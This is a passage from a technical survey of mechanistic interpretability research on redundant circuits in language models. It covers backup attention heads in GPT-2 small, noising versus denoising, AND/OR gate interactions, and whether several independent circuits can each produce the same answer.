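Joint removal shows how much the two groups overlap:

| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Loss when removed together |
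|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together lowers the margin 1.9 times as much as the separate removals do in total. Removing the backups lowers it by 0.30 if the name movers are still there and by 1.02 if they are already gone. With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still 1.27, or odds of about 3.6 to 1 for the right name, so the model has other ways to favour that name.

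### How well growth identifies the backups

To test the score, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and checked where the eight known backups appeared. They evaluated the ranking by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for a random ranking. The growth score had an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best importance score from the intact model. Measuring the heads' effects only after the removal gave 0.758, so much of the improvement comes from subtracting the importance the heads had before it. However, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups.

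These labels favour the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by removing the name movers. So Gong and colleagues built a second list without any removals, made up of five heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model. Growth identified these heads with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single removal.

The ranking of the exposed heads depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage the removal does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in overall effect on the output. With each of these as the primary set, the AUC averaged about 0.40. Rescaling by the normalisation doesn't explain the ranking either, since freezing the normalisation divisors raised the AUC to 0.983.

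Ranking heads in the intact model by how strongly they attend from the end of the sentence to the right name identified the backups with an AUC of 0.96. This doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns only each component's activation, gradient and single-removal effect. But researchers can use this ranking only if they already know that the backups copy names, whereas growth requires them to know only what to remove first.

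### Freezing the backups after removing the name movers

Growth shows that the output depends more on a head once the name movers are gone, but the head itself need not have changed. To test whether its response repairs the damage, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze a set of heads $X$ at their outputs from the intact run. With $m$ as the logit difference, the repair that freezing prevents is

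$$m(\text{remove } S) - m(\text{remove } S,\ \text{freeze } X).$$

Freezing the eight known backups reduced the model's performance by 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest growth reduced it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. The 0.57 drop is about half of the earlier 1.11 increase in the backups' direct contribution. Later heads can still react to the freezing, which may offset part of the damage.

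Like freezing in the small networks, this test separates preemption from symmetric overdetermination, but it can't separate a backup from an eraser. Suppose A contributes 1 and B makes up 0.7 of the loss when A is removed. Freezing B prevents a gain of 0.7 whether B is a backup held at 0 or an eraser held at −0.7. In GPT-2 small, the eight heads ranked highest by the gradient-based score included none of the known backups, but freezing them caused a drop of 1.36, more than freezing the backups did. To tell backups from erasers, one still has to look at each head's contribution in the intact run.

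Gong and colleagues also compared each head's growth with the repair lost when that head alone was frozen. They removed name movers, S-inhibition heads, duplicate token heads or induction heads (which help continue a repeated sequence), each on three kinds of prompt. The two rankings correlated positively in 11 of the 12 cases, but the correlation averaged only 0.123. It was 0.20 for the name movers and 0.03 for the duplicate token heads.

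Growth is therefore a weak guide to which heads repair the damage, even though it identifies the known backups well. One possible reason is that an already active head can become more important without changing its output. Its growth is then positive, but freezing it has no effect.

Results from eight other language models are also mixed. After removing four induction heads, Gong and colleagues removed the ten remaining heads with the highest growth. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing ten random heads, but it did more damage than removing the next ten induction heads in only five.

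### Noising and denoising

Swapping a component's output in both directions also combines information from different conditions. Noising, of which resample ablation is one form, puts the component's output from a corrupted prompt into a normal run, and denoising puts its output from a normal prompt into a corrupted run. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) treat noising as a test of whether the component's normal output is necessary for the answer, and denoising as a test of whether that output is sufficient to restore the answer.

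Noising and denoising can give different results even without redundancy. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising detects the head, the neuron and both input words, while denoising detects only the neuron. Restoring the head's output doesn't recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing, but restoring the neuron's output does because it already reflects both words. A component can therefore be sufficient to restore the answer while depending on earlier components that denoising misses.

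The AND, OR and ADDER gates in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* illustrate the general pattern. In the paper's toy transformer, two heads, $A_1$ and $A_2$, each write 1, except in the ADDER gate, where $A_2$ writes 1.5. The MLP receives their sum $x$ and computes $\max(0, x-1)$ for AND, $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ for OR and $\max(0, x)$ for ADDER.

| Active heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
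| $A_1$ and $A_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Only $A_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only $A_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising starts in the top row and switches off one head, so it doesn't detect the inputs to the OR gate, because the other head is enough to keep the gate on. Denoising starts in the bottom row and switches on one head, so it doesn't detect the inputs to the AND gate, which still lacks its other input.

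A search can do slightly better if it makes each removal permanent before testing the next component. With noising, it discards whichever OR input it tests first, then keeps the other because removing both would change the output. Which input it recovers therefore depends on the order of testing. Gradient-based estimates miss both because they assess each input with the others still active.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The comparison fits causes that are active together, but not a dormant backup. Noising does not detect a dormant backup because removing it changes nothing. Denoising does not detect it either, because the backup's output copied from the normal run is close to zero. AND and OR gates also cannot represent a component that is active only when another is not. Researchers can detect such a backup only by removing the main cause and seeing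 what changes.

### Finding the gates in GPT-2 small

The gate analysis used circuit searches with both noising and denoising. It classified a connection as AND if only the noising search kept it, OR if only the denoising search kept it, and ADDER if both did. It tested three search methods on three tasks, including indirect object identification and "greater-than".

They then removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. For OR gates, removing one did little damage, and for ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. These patterns fit the definitions, but partly because the searches had already sorted the connections by the effects of noising and denoising.

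Better evidence comes from repeating the searches with 30 random seeds. If noising recovers an arbitrary one of several OR inputs, different runs should find different circuits. For 1,000-connection circuits on the indirect object task, pairs of circuits found by noising alone differed by more connections than pairs found by combining both directions. The gap was about 22 connections for a greedy search, about 90 for a method that learns which connections to keep, and only about 5 for a gradient-based method, which tends to miss all the OR inputs instead of choosing one at random.

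When the combined search and the noising search found circuits of equal size, removing the combined search's circuit damaged the model more, as expected if that circuit included more of the redundant parts. The combined circuits generally reproduced the model's answers about as well as the circuits from noising alone, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes the combined circuits' practical advantage hard to demonstrate.

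On the indirect object task, OR gates mostly connected heads of the same type to a later component. For example, several S-inhibition heads fed one backup name mover. AND gates usually combined different types, such as a duplicate token head and a previous token head feeding an induction head. The connections from the three name movers to the output were part of an ADDER gate. If that classification is correct, the name movers' contributions add up, so these heads aren't simply separate sufficient causes in the way that the rocks that land together are.

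But the classification depends on the search settings. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER connections will appear only in the noising circuit and look like AND connections. The researchers reduce this problem by giving both circuits the same number of connections. The share of each gate also varied with the search method, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much redundancy the model has.

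### Interactions hidden in a single score

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the difference between noising and denoising as a number. Let the first subscript of $Y$ show whether the rest of the model receives the normal prompt (1) or the corrupted one (0), and let the second show the same for the component under test. Then

$$\text{noising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising} = Y_{01} - Y_{00},$$

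$$\text{interaction} = \text{noising} - \text{denoising} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

In the table of gates, the interaction for either input is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for ADDER. A noising score therefore combines the component's effect in the corrupted setting with an interaction that depends on the rest of the model.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities on 1,000 pairs of indirect object sentences. In the corrupted version, they replaced every name so that none appeared twice. The table shows the average effects on the logit difference for some of GPT-2 small's heads.

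| Head | Type | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.82 | 0.38 | −0.44 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. Noising head 9.6 improves the model's answers. The S-inhibition and induction heads show the opposite pattern. Noising them makes the answers much worse, but restoring their normal output by itself in a corrupted run does almost nothing.

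Denoising resembles Hall's blueprint strategy, which identifies a producer by looking at a case where no rival cause is present. It takes what the head wrote about "Mary" in the original run and puts it into a run where no other component supplies that name. It also avoids two errors of path patching, because it can detect both causes when they are symmetric and it lets later components erase what the head wrote.

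On this reading, the table supports the view that the name movers produced "Mary". The near-zero result for head 8.6 fits the view that S-inhibition heads only suppress a competitor, but is weaker evidence, because denoising can also miss a head that needs another component to help produce the output. Both conclusions are inferences from Hall's account, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't discuss.

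The size of the interaction depends on the prompts. If $\delta_M$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts and $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses it, then

$$|\text{interaction}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,K,$$

where $K$ is the greatest curvature of the later computation over the range between the runs. The interaction vanishes if that computation is linear over this range, and it must be small if the prompts produce nearly the same activations. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the sentences by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads similarly, with a correlation of 0.92. With three new names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15.

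### Which components stand in for each other?

The interaction shows that a component overlaps with the rest of the model, but not which part it overlaps with. To find out, Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed components together and compared the joint loss with the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. A greater joint loss means each component matters more once the other is gone.

The results complicate the label "backup name mover". Four of the eight heads behave most like name movers, but three of these (10.10, 10.1 and 9.0) had almost the same effect with or without the name movers present. Head 10.2's effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers were absent. Head 11.2 changed most, from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, and more than half of this change was the loss of its negative effect.

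This may be consistent with the rise in direct contribution that Gong and colleagues found. A head in layer 10 may write more towards "Mary" after the removal while heads in layer 11 cancel the increase. Its direct contribution would then rise without the output depending on it more. The results may also differ because the two groups replaced the heads' outputs with different values. Still, a head's response to losing the name movers can't be inferred from its label.

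MLP layers can overlap in the same way. On the "greater-than" task, removing MLP 1 from GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.37 and removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.52, but removing both lowered it by 1.11, more than the sum of 0.89. The extra loss shows that the two layers partly duplicate each other's work. Finding out whether MLP 2 responds to the loss of MLP 1 or does the overlapping work from the start would require freezing MLP 2. Removing MLP 0 together with any one of the next three layers lowered the score by less than the sum of the separate drops, as one would expect of layers that work in sequence.

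*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also separates redundancy from cooperation between pairs of heads on the indirect object task. Duplicate token and induction heads were the most redundant pair, while induction and S-inhibition heads cooperated most. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise found that each S-inhibition head mattered less once an induction head was removed, because S-inhibition heads rely on information from induction heads.

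Removing more components doesn't always do more damage. In experiments by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, removing the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raised the margin by 1.44 when the circuit was present and lowered it by 1.08 when the circuit was removed. A joint loss therefore can't be divided into fixed contributions from each component.

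### The cost of testing combinations

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Researchers can't feasibly test every possible set, so they need a way to narrow the search.

The growth score takes little compute once someone has chosen a primary set. With three name movers and 141 candidates, it needs 283 runs over the prompts, not counting the intact run. Measuring every pairing of a candidate with a name mover needs 567 runs, misses interactions among more than two components, and gave a slightly lower AUC of 0.927. A gradient-based version of the before-and-after comparison did almost as well as the full method, with an AUC of 0.938.

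But this shortcut does not provide a way to find the primary set. On the indirect object task, Wang and colleagues had already identified the name movers. Knowing just one of the three was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but adding four irrelevant heads reduced the AUC to 0.74.

Other searches find circuits that are small in a weaker sense. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares how many tests these searches need for a network with $n$ components. The number grows with $\log n$ if the circuit must have at least one component whose removal would break it, and with $n^2$ if removing any single component must break it. In both cases, a smaller part of the circuit might still be enough.

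For example, if one head adds 5 to the answer's score and another subtracts 5, removing either alone changes the output greatly, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A search that removes one head at a time will keep both.

Another shortcut is to remove a whole circuit and search again in what remains. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this test on circuits for distinguishing animate from inanimate things. In all four models tested, the second search found no compact circuit that could reproduce the behaviour. The paper notes that a backup might still exist if it involves many more connections or appears only on other prompts. The second search also scored connections with a gradient-based method, and such methods can miss redundant inputs.

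## Whether one behaviour has several sufficient circuits

In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown symmetric overdetermination in a large language model, where two causes are both active on the same prompt and each is sufficient for the answer. Researchers have since found many different circuits that can each perform the same task in the same model. This does not establish overdetermination, because they usually test a circuit by ablating everything else, and a circuit that works alone may play a different role, or none, when the model is intact.

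### Why several circuits can pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses in a dead fish to photographs. The paper illustrates the problem with a small network, which is the earlier symmetric network with an input that varies. The input X is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Parts A and B both copy X, and the output Y is 1 if either part is 1.

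A candidate circuit is a set of parts of a network. Researchers test it by setting all the other parts to 0 and comparing the circuit's output with the whole network's. Interventions on parts outside a circuit do not affect it.

| Circuit | Output | Average error | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0 | $p$ | 0 | 0 |
| A | X | 0 | 1 | X |
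| B | X | 0 | X | 1 |
| A and B | X | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole network | X | | 1 | 1 |

Three circuits pass the faithfulness test perfectly. Requiring the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A alone and B alone. Swapping A and B doesn't change the network, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

Forcing the parts to new values does distinguish the circuits. With A forced to 1, the whole network outputs 1 on every input, while the circuit containing only B still outputs X and is wrong whenever X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both. It is obvious which parts to force in this example, but finding interventions that separate redundant pathways in a large network is an open problem.

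These interventions show which parts belong in the circuit, but not whether A and B were both active in the intact run. Suppose B is a backup that copies X only when A is 0. B then outputs 0 in the intact run, but every entry in the table stays the same. Recording B's output in that run, or using the freezing test described earlier, would distinguish this preemption from symmetric overdetermination. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't distinguish the two, and treats the Hydra effect as overdetermination.

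Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, had already found many such ties in small MLPs trained on Boolean functions, where they could check every candidate explanation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that several circuits had zero error, a single circuit often had several interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size.

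### Nearly separate circuits in language models

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their circuits consist of edges, the connections through which one component reads what an earlier one wrote, and they set all other edges to zero. Their search method learns which edges to keep. It favours circuits that give the right answer, use few edges and leave behind a network that performs badly. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges:

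$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e).$$

Here $E$ contains all the edges, $R$ contains those in the first circuit, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is close to 1 if the search currently favours keeping edge $e$.

On the indirect object task, Chen and colleagues found two circuits that each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the roughly 32,500 edges. They shared 96, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other tests, mostly of grammar, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

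The two circuits for indirect objects shared 64% of their components, so they differed mainly in how they connected those components.

The amount of variety also depends on what the circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, circuits that only had to rank the right name above another overlapped by as little as 6%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, the lowest overlap rose to 34%. Some of the alternative circuits therefore count as sufficient because this ranking is an easy test.

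Bayat Makou and colleagues found different circuits without penalizing overlap. They gave five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, a random sequence of words that began to repeat, which the models had to continue. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixed control set. For each model and condition, they drew three sets of prompts and extracted a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits. In the largest model, circuits from the same band shared about 38% of their edges, and circuits from different bands shared about 37%.

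### Does the answer survive the loss of one circuit?

If two circuits were each sufficient in the intact model, like two rocks that land together, the model could still give the answer after either one was removed. Chen and colleagues removed each circuit separately from GPT-2 small to check whether it was complete. Accuracy fell to 46.2% without the first circuit and 45.8% without the second, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing between two names. Yet removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 edges in place.

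The shared edges may be essential to both circuits. Alternatively, the rest of the network may lower the margin for the right answer, so that a circuit succeeds alone but fails when combined with the rest of the network. Suppose circuits A and B each add 2 to the margin for "Mary", and the rest of the network subtracts 3.

| Parts present | Margin for "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Everything | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 |
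| A alone | 2 |
| B alone | 2 |
| Everything except A | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| Everything except B | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Both circuits pass the sufficiency test, but neither was sufficient in the intact run, where both were needed to outweigh the opposing components. Removing either one reverses the answer, so the answer depended on each of them, which is the opposite of symmetric overdetermination. This example is an inference about what could explain the results, though GPT-2 small does contain opposing components, such as the negative name movers.

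Removal had a similar effect on the copying task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues removed any one of their 75 circuits from its model, accuracy fell to 0.44% or less. None of the models had another circuit that could perform the task afterwards.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* covers GPT-2 small and three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The models had to favour animate nouns after "The bridge was inspected by the" and inanimate ones after "The bridge was flooded by the". Removing the 20 highest-ranked edges reduced faithfulness below 0.1 in every model, while removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. A second search, run after removing the circuit, found no strong compact backup (see the previous section).

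This is evidence against a second, fully separate circuit, but it doesn't rule out redundancy in later layers. The connection from the input to the first MLP layer was among the highest-ranked edges, and if every route needs that connection, removing it disables the alternatives too. Repeated searches on different samples found circuits that overlapped by 80% to 100%. This shows that the search is stable, but not that the circuit is unique, because nothing prevented the searches from selecting the same edges again.

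### What the alternatives have in common

Chen and colleagues repeated their search 20 times on the indirect object task. The circuits had 929 edges on average. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They conclude that the circuits don't converge on a common core, but 20 random sets of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common. The 11 shared edges also gave the right name on more than 90% of prompts with everything else set to zero.

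They then found a circuit of three edges that was 86.7% accurate. Removing these three edges from the larger circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%, and searches that excluded them found no circuit with accuracy above 80%. The 20 circuits are therefore better described as variations around a shared part than as 20 independent causes.

Chen and colleagues did find sparse, accurate circuits without the three edges when they searched separately on sentences with each order of names. They take this as evidence that no edge is indispensable. But within each set of sentences, the right name is always in the same position in the opening clause, first in one set and second in the other. A circuit could therefore succeed by copying the name in that position, without detecting which name occurs twice.

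The shared part of the circuits is clearer on the copying task. In the four larger models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Of the edges specific to one condition, 87% to 93% appeared in only one of that condition's three extractions. Used alone, the condition-specific edges scored zero. When added to the edges common to all conditions, they improved performance on other word frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on the frequency where they were found.

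These differences probably come from the search. As with the OR gates, the search keeps only one of two interchangeable edges, and which one it keeps can depend on a small difference between samples. The researchers also swapped internal states between prompts with common and rare words. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time, and almost equally often for swaps within and between frequency bands.

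A control experiment showed that their method can detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by using a memorized table, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that different components handled copying and table lookup. Circuits for different jobs overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for circuits extracted repeatedly for the same job, and edges specific to one job did not help with the other.

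Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between an unstable search, a model that permits several minimal circuits, and a model that contains duplicate mechanisms. They note that only targeted ablation of several circuits would give specific evidence of duplicate mechanisms.

### Sufficient alone, but opposed to the answer in the intact model

Chen and colleagues' three-edge circuit runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of head 10.7, and then to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so this circuit produces the right answer through a head that normally makes that answer less likely.

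The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so nothing in the circuit determines where the head attends, and it presumably attends equally to every position. "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. If the head subtracts 1 from a name's score for each mention, "John" loses 2 and "Mary" loses 1, so "Mary" ends up with the higher score. Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it shows how a circuit could be sufficient on its own without having produced the answer in the intact run.

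Removing any one of the three edges from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowers it to about 31%. The edges form a single chain, which breaks when any one is removed, so they can't be substitutes for one another. The second removal must lower accuracy through other routes that share these components, but Chen and colleagues don't identify those routes.

They distinguish their circuits from backup heads because they believe the circuits are already active during normal operation, but their test can't establish this. Setting every other edge to zero is a drastic removal that could itself activate backup heads, so a circuit made of backups might also pass. To show that a circuit was active, researchers would have to measure what its components write in the intact model.

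### Must circuits with little overlap exist?

Chen and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If the contributions of edges simply add up, many different sets of edges should have nearly the same total, just as different handfuls of coins can have the same value. Their theorem concludes that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve the model's accuracy. It relies on these assumptions:

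- The contributions of edges add up, with no normalisation, and the output responds almost linearly when edges are removed.
- Using a circuit instead of the full model changes every logit by less than half the lead of the top token.
- Two sets of edges exist that overlap little and have nearly equal total contributions.

The theorem adds little, because its second assumption already guarantees that the circuits preserve the model's predictions, and its third is that a suitable pair exists.

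A supporting argument tries to derive the pair by counting. It sorts all circuits with $s$ edges into bins according to their total contribution. If there are enough circuits per bin, some bin must contain two that overlap little. If each bin has width $w$ and no edge can contribute more than $B$, the number of bins can't exceed

$$\bigl(1 + \lceil 2sB / w \rceil\bigr)^{D},$$

where $D$ is the number of prompts times the number of outputs compared on each.

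The simplified version of GPT-2 small used in the proof has 12 × 13 = 156 edges and therefore fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any given size. The bound on the number of bins is at least $2^D$. Once $D$ reaches 156, which takes only 78 prompts with two logits each, the proof no longer guarantees that any two circuits share a bin, although some may still do so, as the experiments indicate.

### Separate groups of neurons that can each change the answer

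In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) used questions that require two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The first step gives "Simba" and the second gives "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested every subset by replacing activations with those from the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?"

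In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Yavuz then measured all 4,096 subsets of each group. Between one and eight neurons were enough to change the answer, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common were each enough.

Each of these subsets is sufficient to change the answer, which is different from being sufficient to produce it. Replacing either subset changed "Scar" to "Simba", so the original answer depended on both. In symmetric overdetermination, replacing either cause alone would have left the answer unchanged.

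Addition can explain why separate subsets have this power. Suppose the margin for "Scar" is 3 and replacing any one of four neurons lowers it by 2. Replacing any two is then enough, so the first two and the last two form separate subsets. If the margin is 5, it takes three neurons, and any two groups of three must overlap. Similarly, Yavuz found separate subsets in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

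### Has anyone shown symmetric overdetermination?

None of these circuit studies meets the standard implied by Mueller's remark. To meet it, researchers would have to find two groups of components that both write towards the answer in the intact run. The model would have to still give the answer when either group is removed and the other stays frozen, but not when both are removed.

Some results come closer to symmetric overdetermination than the circuit searches do. The OR gates in GPT-2 small fit it, but for the inputs to particular components and not for a whole answer. Ye's sorting models also fit it, but they aren't language models. Dutta and colleagues (2024), cited by Bayat Makou and colleagues, found that when Llama-2 7B reasons step by step, several pathways write the answer at the same time, each using a different part of the text. This is good evidence that the pathways are active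 together, but showing that each was sufficient would also take removal experiments.

The circuit searches provide no new evidence of preemption either, because they didn't record how components changed when others were removed. The best evidence for preemption still comes from individual backup heads. The searches by Chen and colleagues and by Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly show that many circuits satisfy their criteria.

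### What a circuit claim should state

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends treating a circuit as an estimate that depends on stated assumptions. Researchers should specify the behaviour and inputs they want to explain, the interventions whose results the circuit must predict, the kinds of circuits they considered and their measure of error. They should also report how much error remains and any other circuits that fit equally well. If a search covers only a few candidates and finds a single best circuit, that circuit's uniqueness is partly an assumption.

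The paper also recommends running the same analysis on networks with randomized weights, to check whether the method finds equally good explanations where there is no learned mechanism. This needn't take much compute. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Controls should also match the claim. In a separate experiment on questions about capital cities, Yavuz found that zeroing 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, so there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about a particular city.

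Researchers should also report exactly what they left in place. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, rather than only the selected edges, raised the accuracy of the part common to all conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

A claim that a circuit produced an answer also requires measuring what its components wrote in the intact run and whether that reached the output. Without that measurement, the claim for the first of Chen and colleagues' two circuits should be narrower. When all edges except the circuit's 1,158 are set to zero, the model favours the right name on every test prompt, and removing those 1,158 edges from the full model reduces accuracy to 46%. At least one other circuit that shares few of these edges gives similar results, and it is unknown whether either circuit carried the name in the intact model.
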